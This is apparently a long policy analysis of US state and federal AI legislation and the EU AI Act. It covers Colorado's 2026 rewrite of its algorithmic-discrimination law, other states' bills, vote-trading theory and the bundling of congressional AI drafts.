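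A magistrate judge granted the pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order shields companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The lawsuit put pressure on Colorado's legislators, but no court decided whether any of xAI's claims were right.

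### What the 2026 rewrite removed and kept

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 with about two weeks left in the session, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The new law largely follows the working group's framework. The table compares it with the act it replaced.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
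| Separate standard of algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Deployers, at least yearly | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Telling consumers that they are dealing with an AI system | Any system meant to interact with them | Removed |
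| Documents from developer to deployer | Yes, including tests for bias | Kept, without the tests for bias |
| Notice before a decision | To each person | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons and the system's role | Kept in part; the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Kept "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

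One of these cuts removed the old act's clearest add-on, the rule about telling consumers that they are dealing with AI. Colorado dealt with chatbots in a separate act that Polis signed two weeks later. The other cuts removed provisions that served the act's core purpose. For example, the law no longer requires an employer that buys a program to score CVs to check whether the program marks down women. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

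The rewrite does give older discrimination laws more force. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under those laws, and requires courts to divide responsibility according to fault. It also voids any contract term between the two that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor that can't shift its liability to its customers has some reason to test its product. But someone still has to bring a case, and a rejected applicant still can't see how the program treated other applicants.

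The duties also still apply widely despite the cuts. The 2024 act excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the internal paperwork. The new law has no size threshold, though it abolished most of that paperwork. It dropped legal services but still covers seven areas of life. Health-care organisations are mostly exempt unless a decision concerns a job or financial assistance, and insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

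The invented Denver company in the previous section, which hires 40 people from 2,000 applicants, no longer has to write the four to seven internal documents, and it can post one notice instead of giving 2,000 individual ones. It must still write to all 1,960 rejected applicants, and may have to hold the same 98 reviews. By the Californian estimates used in that example, dropping the impact assessment saves only about $6,800 of a first-year cost of $31,000 to $42,000. The real saving would be larger, because a posted notice is cheaper and the estimate left out the cost of the risk programme. But much of the work was dealing with applicants, and legislators kept a good deal of it.

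Colorado's legislators gave Attorney General Phil Weiser $46,190 for the first year, assuming his department would need four-tenths of an extra position. That is very little staff if Weiser was right in 2025 that supervising deployers would be a massive challenge. The new law gives him fewer documents to read, but he still has to find the employers and landlords who never post a notice. New York City's enforcers had particular trouble with this under a much narrower law.

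### Where Colorado's law stands now

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day. It requires Weiser to adopt rules by the same date. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) dates the first draft of those rules to 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the Attorney General's office accepted comments until the end of a hearing on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). That left businesses less than ten weeks between the hearing and the law's start date.

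The draft shows how hard it is to define precisely which tools this kind of law covers. The statute covers a tool only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Suppose a program recommends rejecting an applicant and the recruiter, after reading the CV, agrees. The October draft would presume that the program had influenced the decision, though the employer could rebut this by showing that the recruiter had reviewed the evidence independently. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". The objection is reasonable when the recruiter is careful, but without some presumption any employer could say that the recruiter had decided alone, which is how firms can avoid New York City's law.

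Crenshaw also objected to rules that would make deployers name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, where the statute requires "types, categories, and sources". The Chamber wanted at least a year to comply after the rules became final. Weiser's office promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw noted that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs, so Colorado is about to start a second version of the law without having measured the burden that caused the first to fail.

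It's less clear when anyone could face a penalty. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reads the court's pause as covering SB 26-189 too, with xAI's motion due within 28 days after Weiser completes the rules. According to Bloomberg Government, the passage of a replacement law could also have started that 28-day period. EPIC thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) was still telling privacy professionals to prepare for 1 January. It is safest to assume the duties start then, even if penalties come later.

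In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the rewrite that repealed the 2024 act, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione replaced his broad HB 1709 with a new bill, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. HB 149 has no duty of reasonable care for private companies, no impact assessments and no right of appeal. It forbids anyone to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, to encourage suicide or crime, or to produce certain illegal sexual images. It expressly states that a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. A hiring program that marks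 down applicants for gaps in employment, and so rejects more women, would not break this law unless someone intended it to discriminate.

HB 149 kept many of the additions. It still has the sandbox programme and the AI council, though the council now has seven members and cannot issue binding rules. It bans social scoring by government agencies and requires them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. If HB 1709 was meant to prevent discrimination, Capriglione removed most of its core and kept several of the add-ons. California's legislators had similarly cut SB 1047's safety duties and kept CalCompute. In both states the add-ons cost private companies almost nothing, so companies had little reason to fight them.

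Virginia's HB 2094 was closer to Colorado's act, requiring reasonable care, risk programmes and impact assessments. But it was narrower, because it treated a system as high-risk only if its output was the principal basis for a decision. A hiring tool whose score a recruiter only glanced at would not have qualified. Penalties were $1,000 for an ordinary violation and up to $10,000 for a wilful one, compared with Colorado's maximum of $20,000. Governor Glenn Youngkin still vetoed the bill in March 2025, arguing that its rigid framework would burden startups and small firms without legal departments most, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and misuse of data.

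Connecticut took three attempts to pass an AI bill. Its Senate passed Maroney's SB 2 in 2024, but the House never voted on it after Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney brought back a reduced version in 2025, which passed the Senate but again died in the House. He succeeded in 2026 with SB 5, which Lamont signed.

Connecticut's SB 5 covers more subjects than the Colorado act did, including hiring tools, companion chatbots, frontier models and synthetic content (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Since 1 October 2026, employers filing the official notice of a mass layoff have had to disclose whether AI or other technological change caused it, and a company can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system. The chatbot rules take effect in January 2027, and fuller disclosure requirements for hiring tools in October 2027. Mills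 wrongly reports that Colorado's new law requires impact assessments, so the finer details about Connecticut's law deserve some caution.

Even so, SB 5 is a difficult case for judging laws by how many goals they have. Its rules for chatbots have little to do with its rules for hiring, yet it passed where two more focused bills had failed. MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* still counts Connecticut among the states that scaled back in 2026, which makes sense if "scaled back" refers to the weight of the duties rather than the number of subjects.

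The next table sets these bills beside the frontier laws.

| Bill or law | Scope | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers in eight areas; care, assessments, notices | Enacted in 2024, delayed in 2025, replaced before it started |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers in seven areas; mostly disclosure | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Texas HB 1709 | Colorado's approach plus bans, privacy, training grants and a sandbox | Abandoned in favour of HB 149 |
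| Texas HB 149 | Bans on intentional misuse, rules for agencies, a sandbox | In force since January 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado's approach with a higher threshold | Vetoed in 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Colorado's approach, reduced in 2025 | Died in the House in 2024 and 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Hiring, layoffs, chatbots, synthetic content, frontier models | Enacted; partly in force since October 2026 |
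| California SB 1047 | Frontier developers; safety duties, audits and shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; mostly disclosure | Weakened, then enacted; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; mostly disclosure | Enacted, then amended with lower fines; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; disclosure and yearly audits | Enacted; starts January 2027, audits from 2028 |

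### The European Union's AI Act

The EU put both kinds of rule into one law, the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and has four layers, each with its own timetable.

| Layer | Examples | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring; reading workers' emotions | February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | Hiring, credit scoring and school admission; AI in products such as toys and lifts | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
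| Disclosure | Chatbots; deepfakes | Mostly August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The rules for high-risk systems resemble Colorado's original act but require more. The company that makes a system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it complies with the law before selling it. Companies and public bodies that use the system have lighter duties.

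The Act's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the American frontier laws. Every maker of such a model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

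These general-purpose rules were a late addition. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it followed the EU's approach to product safety, in which a manufacturer checks a lift or a toy against technical standards before selling it. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, which doesn't work well for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and explain chemistry. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the member states' governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament wrote its own rules for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on these models, and the dispute nearly caused the negotiations to fail before negotiators reached a deal in December.

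Part of this addition belonged in the bill under the add-on test. An employer's hiring tool may run on somebody else's model, and the tool's maker needs information from the model's developer to assess the tool properly. Testing a model for help with chemical weapons did not belong, because the rules on hiring and lifts would work equally well without it. A strict opponent of everything-bagel lawmaking would have told the EU in 2023 to finish its product-safety law and leave the weapons tests for another bill.

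An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for products, the National Law Review reported. The Commission's main reason was that standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. Several governments had also been slow to appoint enforcers. The same amendment, which was meant to simplify the Act, added a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people.

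The EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would have included these rules, and the Commission refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This broad law therefore has the strongest penalties for frontier developers in this comparison. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

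A separate European frontier law might have been tidier, but it would have come later. The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a separate law would have entered into force in about September 2026 if the Commission had proposed it in June 2023, and its duties would have started later still. A narrow bill could well have moved faster, but it would have faced the objections of France, Germany and Italy without a popular product-safety law attached.

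Even so, the contrast between the Act's two sets of rules is good evidence for narrow coverage. The same institutions passed both, and companies lobbied against both. But the general-purpose rules apply to a small number of developers, who could follow a code of practice that independent experts had drafted with the developers' input. The high-risk rules needed enforcers in 27 countries and technical standards that would suit everyone from banks to toymakers.

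### Did breadth cause the trouble?

Critics inside Colorado worried about compliance and enforcement. They objected to how many organisations the act covered and how much each would have to do. Klein's complaint fits these objections only loosely, because the main critics did not say the act had too many goals. Polis and Weiser both supported its goal of preventing discrimination, while xAI attacked that goal directly.

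Federal pressure came too late to explain most of what happened. Polis announced his reservations in May 2024, and legislators delayed the act in August 2025, both before Trump issued his executive order. The working group proposed dropping bias audits in March 2026, before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably made it easier to pass a rewrite within two weeks, and it gave legislators a reason to drop the separate discrimination standard. It's harder to judge the influence of earlier federal proposals, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. Polis supported that ban, so he wasn't simply giving in to federal pressure.

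Vague terms such as "substantial factor" did real damage because they gave companies good reason to fear the worst. But Virginia's bill failed even though it was drafted more clearly and had a much higher threshold. Colorado's legislators didn't solve the problem in 2026 either, because they left Weiser to work out what it means to "materially influence" a decision. Vagueness seems to make a law with heavy duties more frightening, since a company that can't tell whether it is covered has to prepare as if it were. The same uncertainty does little harm when the duty is only to post a notice.

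Lobbying is the hardest cause to separate from breadth. Technology companies also fought narrow bills such as SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a narrow scope doesn't prevent lobbying. But a law that covers banks, hospitals, landlords and software firms gives all of them a reason to lobby, and can set them against each other. The August 2025 deal collapsed mainly over whether developers or deployers should be liable for discrimination, a dispute that a law covering only developers would have avoided. In 2026 legislators settled it by dividing liability according to fault.

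The weight of a bill's duties explains the American outcomes better than its breadth does. Heavy bills require companies to assess their systems or meet a standard of care, while light ones mostly require disclosure or forbid deliberate misuse. The heavy broad bills in Colorado, Texas, Virginia and Connecticut never took effect, and Newsom vetoed the heavy narrow one, SB 1047. The light bills, both broad and narrow, passed, including Connecticut's multi-subject law, with the exception of the reduced SB 2 of 2025. There are few cases, however, and it is easy to classify a bill as heavy once you know that it failed.

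Among the laws that impose heavy duties, the narrower ones have fared better. Illinois enacted yearly audits for frontier developers, and the EU's tests for the most powerful models are already enforceable, while its duties for high-risk systems are on hold. The earlier formula for compliance load predicts this pattern. Eight developers can bear an expensive duty, but politicians have mostly backed away from imposing one on thousands of employers, who can tolerate only cheap ones.

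California may be about to show that a state can keep heavier duties. Its privacy rules for automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new law and go further in some ways. In many cases, people can opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that the rules exempt most businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. The rules also apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement. California kept its duties heavier by applying them to fewer firms and systems, while Colorado lightened its duties and still covers almost everyone.

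## Why legislators bundle, and when bundling loses votes

Connecticut's legislators passed an AI law covering hiring, layoffs, chatbots and frontier models after two narrower bills had died. Adding subjects to a bill can win it more votes, because legislators who care about different things can support each other's measures. Political scientists call this vote trading, or logrolling.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Under majority rule, the vote of a legislator who mildly dislikes a measure counts as much as the vote of one whose constituents badly need it. Trading lets legislators give up their votes on measures they care little about in return for support on measures they care about a lot.

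Suppose three legislators, Adams, Baker and Cole, are considering three measures. The numbers are invented and are each legislator's gain or loss from each measure. Each legislator votes for any bill that leaves them better off overall.

| | Child safety | Preemption | Those two together | Copyright | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | +5 | −2 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Baker | −2 | +5 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
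| Cole | −2 | −2 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Votes in favour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Child safety and preemption each lose 2–1 alone, but pass 2–1 as a single bill. The sponsors then add copyright to win over Cole. Cole likes the addition but still dislikes the bill as a whole, and Adams now has a reason to vote no, so the bill fails. If copyright had been worth 5 to Cole instead of 2, the bill would have passed with Baker and Cole in favour and Adams opposed. The sponsors therefore need to know whether an addition changes the vote of the person it pleases, and whether it loses them a vote they already had.

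### When trades leave everyone worse off

In the table, child safety and preemption together produce a net gain of 2, so trading votes passes a worthwhile package that separate votes would have blocked. But trading can also waste money, as Buchanan and Tullock explained with the example of 100 farmers who vote on repairing their local roads and share the cost equally. If each repair costs $1,000 and is worth $600 to the farmer who lives there, a coalition of 51 farmers can vote to repair only its own roads. Each member pays $510 in tax for a $600 benefit, while all 100 farmers together spend $51,000 on repairs worth $30,600.

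The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of trades can hurt even the people who make them. Suppose every measure is worth 5 to its sponsor and −3 to each of the other two legislators. Adams and Baker pass a bill containing one measure from each of them, which leaves them each 2 better off and Cole 6 worse off. Baker and Cole then do the same with two new measures, and so do Adams and Cole. Each legislator has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, so all three are 2 worse off than if they had passed nothing.

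This resembles Klein's complaint that standards accumulate, each with its own defender, while nobody is responsible for the total. But the paradox depends on the size of the losses. If each measure made the other legislators lose 2 instead of 3, the same three trades would leave everyone 2 better off. A critic of a bundle therefore has to show that its parts do large harm to outsiders, not just that it has many parts.

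### Why they use one bill

Two legislators could trade votes on separate bills, but the one whose measure passed first could then break the promise. Putting both measures in one bill removes that risk and saves time. On 21 July 2026, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). If each contested bill takes four days of Senate debate, the Senate could debate only eight in that time, even if it did nothing else.

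Congressional leaders also treat some bills as essential to pass, because without them the government would run out of money or the armed forces would lack legal authority for their programmes. The political scientist Glen Krutz studied such bills in *Hitching a Ride* (2001), a history of omnibus legislation in Congress since the Second World War. He counted a major bill as omnibus if it was unusually long and covered at least three major policy areas or ten smaller ones. He argued that leaders typically build an omnibus bill around a core with wide support, then attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. Members accept the attachments because they want the core, and critics have less chance to single out any one attachment.

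A bundle can also compensate groups that lose something. Jones defended the climate law's benefits for unions and left-behind communities as this kind of compensation. Preemption takes laws away from states and from the people those laws protect, so its supporters often have to offer federal protections in return. Legislators who cut such compensation because they see it as an add-on may lose the part of the majority that voted yes because of it.

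### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill, a provision that would have removed rules rather than added them. Attaching it to that bill was attractive because the Senate can pass this type of bill with a simple majority, while most contested bills need 60 votes to end debate.

The House passed it 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, said the following month that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though Republican leaders might have found another vote or dropped the ban. Vote trading doesn't explain why she accepted the ban, because she didn't know about it and got nothing in return.

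Senators linked the ban to the budget by tying it to federal broadband money. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that four Republican senators had vocally opposed the ban from the beginning. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so those four and all 47 Democrats would have had 51 votes to remove it. A 50–50 tie would have left the ban in.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading supporter, made a deal with one of the four, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

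Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On the Senate floor, she listed federal bills on privacy and digital likenesses that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead. Cruz had offered to exempt some of those state laws from the ban, but he could not offer her the federal ones. The Senate then removed the ban 99–1. That margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was, because even Cruz voted to remove it, since he had nothing to gain from casting a losing vote.

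The episode also shows why legislators prefer to put a trade in a single bill. Blackburn could abandon the deal because the Senate's budget procedure let members vote on the moratorium separately, without risking the tax cuts that most Republicans wanted. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* describes committee leaders as frustrated with her reversal and her own priorities as much less likely to advance afterwards. House Republicans then tried to put the moratorium in the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill doesn't help much if opponents can remove it and pass the rest.

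### Single-subject rules

Around 43 state constitutions limit most bills to a single subject, partly to prevent logrolling, so putting an AI moratorium in a tax bill would raise a constitutional problem in most states. Congress has no equivalent rule, although the Senate restricts what can go into budget bills.

In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006), the law professor Michael Gilbert argued that courts should tolerate logrolls, which at least leave a majority better off, but strike down riders. In a logroll, measures that lack majorities of their own pass because their supporters combine. A rider is an unpopular measure attached to a bill that would have passed without it. By that standard, the two-measure bill in the table is acceptable and the AI moratorium is not. But to apply the standard, a judge would need to know how legislators would have voted on each part,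 and legislators rarely have an incentive to disclose that honestly.

Courts mostly ask an easier question, whether the parts of a bill are reasonably related. They usually find that they are, but not always. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), California's Supreme Court held that "fiscal affairs" was too broad a subject for a budget bill with provisions on many unrelated matters. Illinois's Supreme Court rejected "public safety" as a subject in *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997) and struck down a law that mixed criminal penalties with a fee on fuel. In 2013 Oklahoma's Supreme Court struck down a large package of changes to the rules for lawsuits, and legislators then passed much of it again as separate bills in a special session.

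Single-subject rules probably constrain AI bills very little. A lenient court could accept "artificial intelligence" as one subject, which would cover the discrimination duties, training grants and deepfake bans in Texas's HB 1709. CalCompute is even more closely connected to the rest of SB 53. The risk of a violation rises when a sponsor adds rules for technology that needn't involve AI, such as social media, or hides an AI clause in a tax bill.

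Some of the states in this comparison don't face that limit. Connecticut's constitution has no single-subject rule, so legislators could combine layoff notices and companion chatbots in SB 5. New York's rule covers only private and local bills, so it doesn't apply to a statewide law like the RAISE Act. A single-subject rule also wouldn't address compliance overload, since a bill on one subject can cause it too.

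### Blackburn's bundle

On 18 March 2026, less than nine months after the moratorium deal collapsed, Blackburn released her own bundle, a 291-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the most comprehensive US federal AI legislation yet proposed. Blackburn told a Senate hearing that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this".

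Most of the text in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill came from other bills. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* traces parts of it to nine existing proposals, four of them sponsored by Democrats. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* promotes the draft as protection for the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities. Sponsors rarely describe a bill so openly in terms of the people it is meant to please.

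| Part of the draft | Main provisions | Constituency |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Online platforms must take care to prevent harm to minors; no AI companion chatbots for children; age checks | Parents' and family groups |
| Copyright and likeness | People can license their voice and image; copyright holders can use subpoenas to find out whether a model was trained on their work | Musicians, studios, authors, publishers |
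| Liability | Lawsuits against AI developers as makers of faulty products; an end to platforms' legal immunity for users' posts after two years | People harmed by AI or social media |
| Political bias | Outside audits of high-risk systems for political discrimination; politically unbiased models for federal agencies | Conservatives |
| Work and electricity | Quarterly reports on AI-related hiring and layoffs; agreements with data centres to protect electricity customers | Workers and households |
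| Advanced models | Energy Department tests for dangers such as loss of control; a permanent federal AI testing centre | AI-safety groups |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces some state AI laws | AI companies and the White House |

If the draft's core purpose was to replace a patchwork of state AI laws with one national standard, several parts fail the add-on test. The clearest example is ending platforms' immunity, which would affect even a discussion forum that uses no AI. If the purpose was to prevent catastrophes, only the tests and the testing centre clearly belong. Blackburn avoided this problem, as Capriglione had in Texas, by stating a purpose broad enough to cover nearly everything.

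The draft also gave supporters of preemption less than its title suggested. According to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), the outline Blackburn released in December would have displaced state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas. But Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Duball, in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, that the March text would probably leave alone state rules on bias audits and automated decisions, naming Colorado, Illinois and New York. If the frontier provision survived from the outline, the draft would have displaced narrow laws such as SB 53 while leaving the broad ones in place. A company hoping for relief from thousands of impact assessments would have got very little, and it would have faced a new duty of care and new lawsuits.

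### Who supported the draft

In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published supporters' statements in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The 22 organisations it names have interests that roughly match the bill's different parts. Ten represent creators or copyright owners, and four work on AI safety or AI policy. None of the 22 develops AI models. The Nashville Songwriters Association praised the protections for songwriters, and the parents' group ParentsSOS praised the child-safety rules. The AI Policy Network, which wants the government to prepare for superintelligence, praised the Energy Department's tests.

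This is what successful vote trading looks like from outside Congress, but the endorsements give little information about the burdens. Each group mostly described the part it wanted, much as Cole liked the copyright measure in the table. Few of the groups would have to carry out the duties, and none has a vote in the Senate.

Opponents objected to the draft as a whole. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, called it a "blueprint for expansive federal control" in *Profile in Cowardice*. Calli Schroder of EPIC, the privacy group that had protested when Colorado cut its safety duties, told Duball that the draft suffered from "attempting to cover so many parts of a broad-reaching technology at once". She also thought it protected industry interests and failed to deal with AI's real problems. Her complaint is close to Klein's, but it comes from an organisation that favours strong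 regulation and is directed at a bill named after a Republican president. Klein wrote about liberals because he wanted liberal government to work, and the theory of vote trading gives no reason to think conservatives are less prone to bundling.

### From 291 pages to a smaller trade

Blackburn never expected the whole draft to pass. She told Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook*, that it would need "additions and subtractions", but she would insist on two child-safety measures. These were the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which gives platforms a duty of care toward minors, and the GUARD Act, which contains the ban on companion chatbots for children. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which had endorsed the draft, told Mitchell that both might have enough support to pass Congress if separated from the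 rest. If so, the two popular measures were adding support for the rest of the draft and might have moved faster without it.

By June the negotiators were considering a smaller bundle. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Blackburn was offering the White House preemption of some state laws in return for KOSA, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on voices and likenesses. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, objected from a free-market position that the deal would give up free expression online to get free markets.

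The trade resembles the one in the first two columns of the table, but with two chambers instead of two legislators. The Senate had already passed KOSA with another child-privacy bill by 91–3 in 2024, but the package died in the House, where opponents objected on free-speech grounds. Blackburn therefore needed something to offer House Republicans, and preemption was an obvious candidate because they had twice tried to pass it.

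But what each side demanded for its support could drive away the other side's supporters. In The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, one advocate said his side would oppose any bill that preempted more than it protected. Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package, partly because of the preemption and partly because the package now included a bill that could shift some responsibility for child safety to Apple's and Google's app stores. Adding that bill may have helped end Meta's opposition, but it gave Apple and Google a reason to object. Meta's change of position also alarmed another advocate.

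The House, meanwhile, passed its own bundle. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a Republican-led committee that combined 12 bills into one and approved it on a party-line vote in March. The committee's Republican and Democratic leaders then agreed to let states pass stricter laws, and added privacy protections for minors and a register of data brokers. The House passed the result 267–117 on 29 June, with 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority the procedure required. The final bill had more parts than the one Democrats had opposed in committee. The weaker preemption of state laws probably won them over, because it removed what they objected to most.

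But the House bill had no duty of care, so Blackburn, Cantwell and another senator opposed it. On 20 July Trump met Blackburn and Cruz at the White House but did not endorse her package. Politico's sources said Cruz doubted its chances, though Punchbowl News later reported that he would support it, according to Duball. The Senate Commerce Committee later separated the subjects. It scheduled KOSA for a vote with other child-safety bills, while Cruz kept frontier AI for a different session, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *Its the Final Countdown*.

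Splitting the bundle didn't produce quick agreement. Cruz was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled by late September. Both senators told Everett and Gold (2026) that there would be no committee action before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). So the draft's size can't be the only reason Congress didn't pass it. The president's hesitation, the quarrel with the House and the shortage of time would have obstructed a shorter bill too.

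Blackburn's draft has not become law, and she won't be in the next Congress to revive it because she won the race for governor of Tennessee in November (Knox, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn wins Tennessee gubernatorial race*). As governor, she may soon sign the kind of state AI laws her draft would have preempted. House members had meanwhile been working on another large bundle, the 269-page Great American AI Act.

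## How Congress split a 269-page AI draft into a frontier-only bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a 74-page bill that kept the draft's rules for frontier models, many of them rewritten, and left out nearly everything else. Because the two versions had the same sponsors and drew comments from several of the same critics, they are about as close to a before-and-after test of splitting up a broad bill as AI legislation offers, although the sponsors changed more than the number of subjects.

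### What the June draft contained

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has 45 sections in four titles, excluding the section that names the act. Only 11 are in the title on frontier AI, including clauses on financial fraud, the impersonation of federal officials and free speech. The largest title has 21 sections on schooling and work, from AI lessons for children to new federal survey questions about AI. Three sections cover cybersecurity, and the remaining ten cover research and international cooperation, including a national computing resource for researchers and the development of liquid cooling.

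Like Blackburn's draft, this one drew on existing proposals. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces parts of it to several bipartisan bills, including one that would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models.

The frontier rules closely followed state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and have a licensed outside organisation review it every six months. Smaller frontier developers would have had lighter duties, and all would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In return, Congress would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate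 the development of AI models.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan accepted it in exchange for federal oversight, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unprecedented hacking abilities that spring. So the central trade, preemption for oversight, was within the frontier title, and neither sponsor's main demand depended on the sections about schools or cooling.

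Most of the draft fails the add-on test if it is judged as a bill about catastrophic risk. But the extra sections would have added little to companies' compliance work, because most of them called for studies, scholarships or data from federal agencies. The clearest exception would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, estimate the share of job losses it caused and describe any retraining they had offered. If the draft was overloaded, the extra sections were more likely to make it harder to pass than to burden companies.

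### What the critics objected to

Preemption drew the most opposition. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove it from the plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). State lawmakers in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, warned that a federal framework could severely weaken consumer protections, including data privacy laws.

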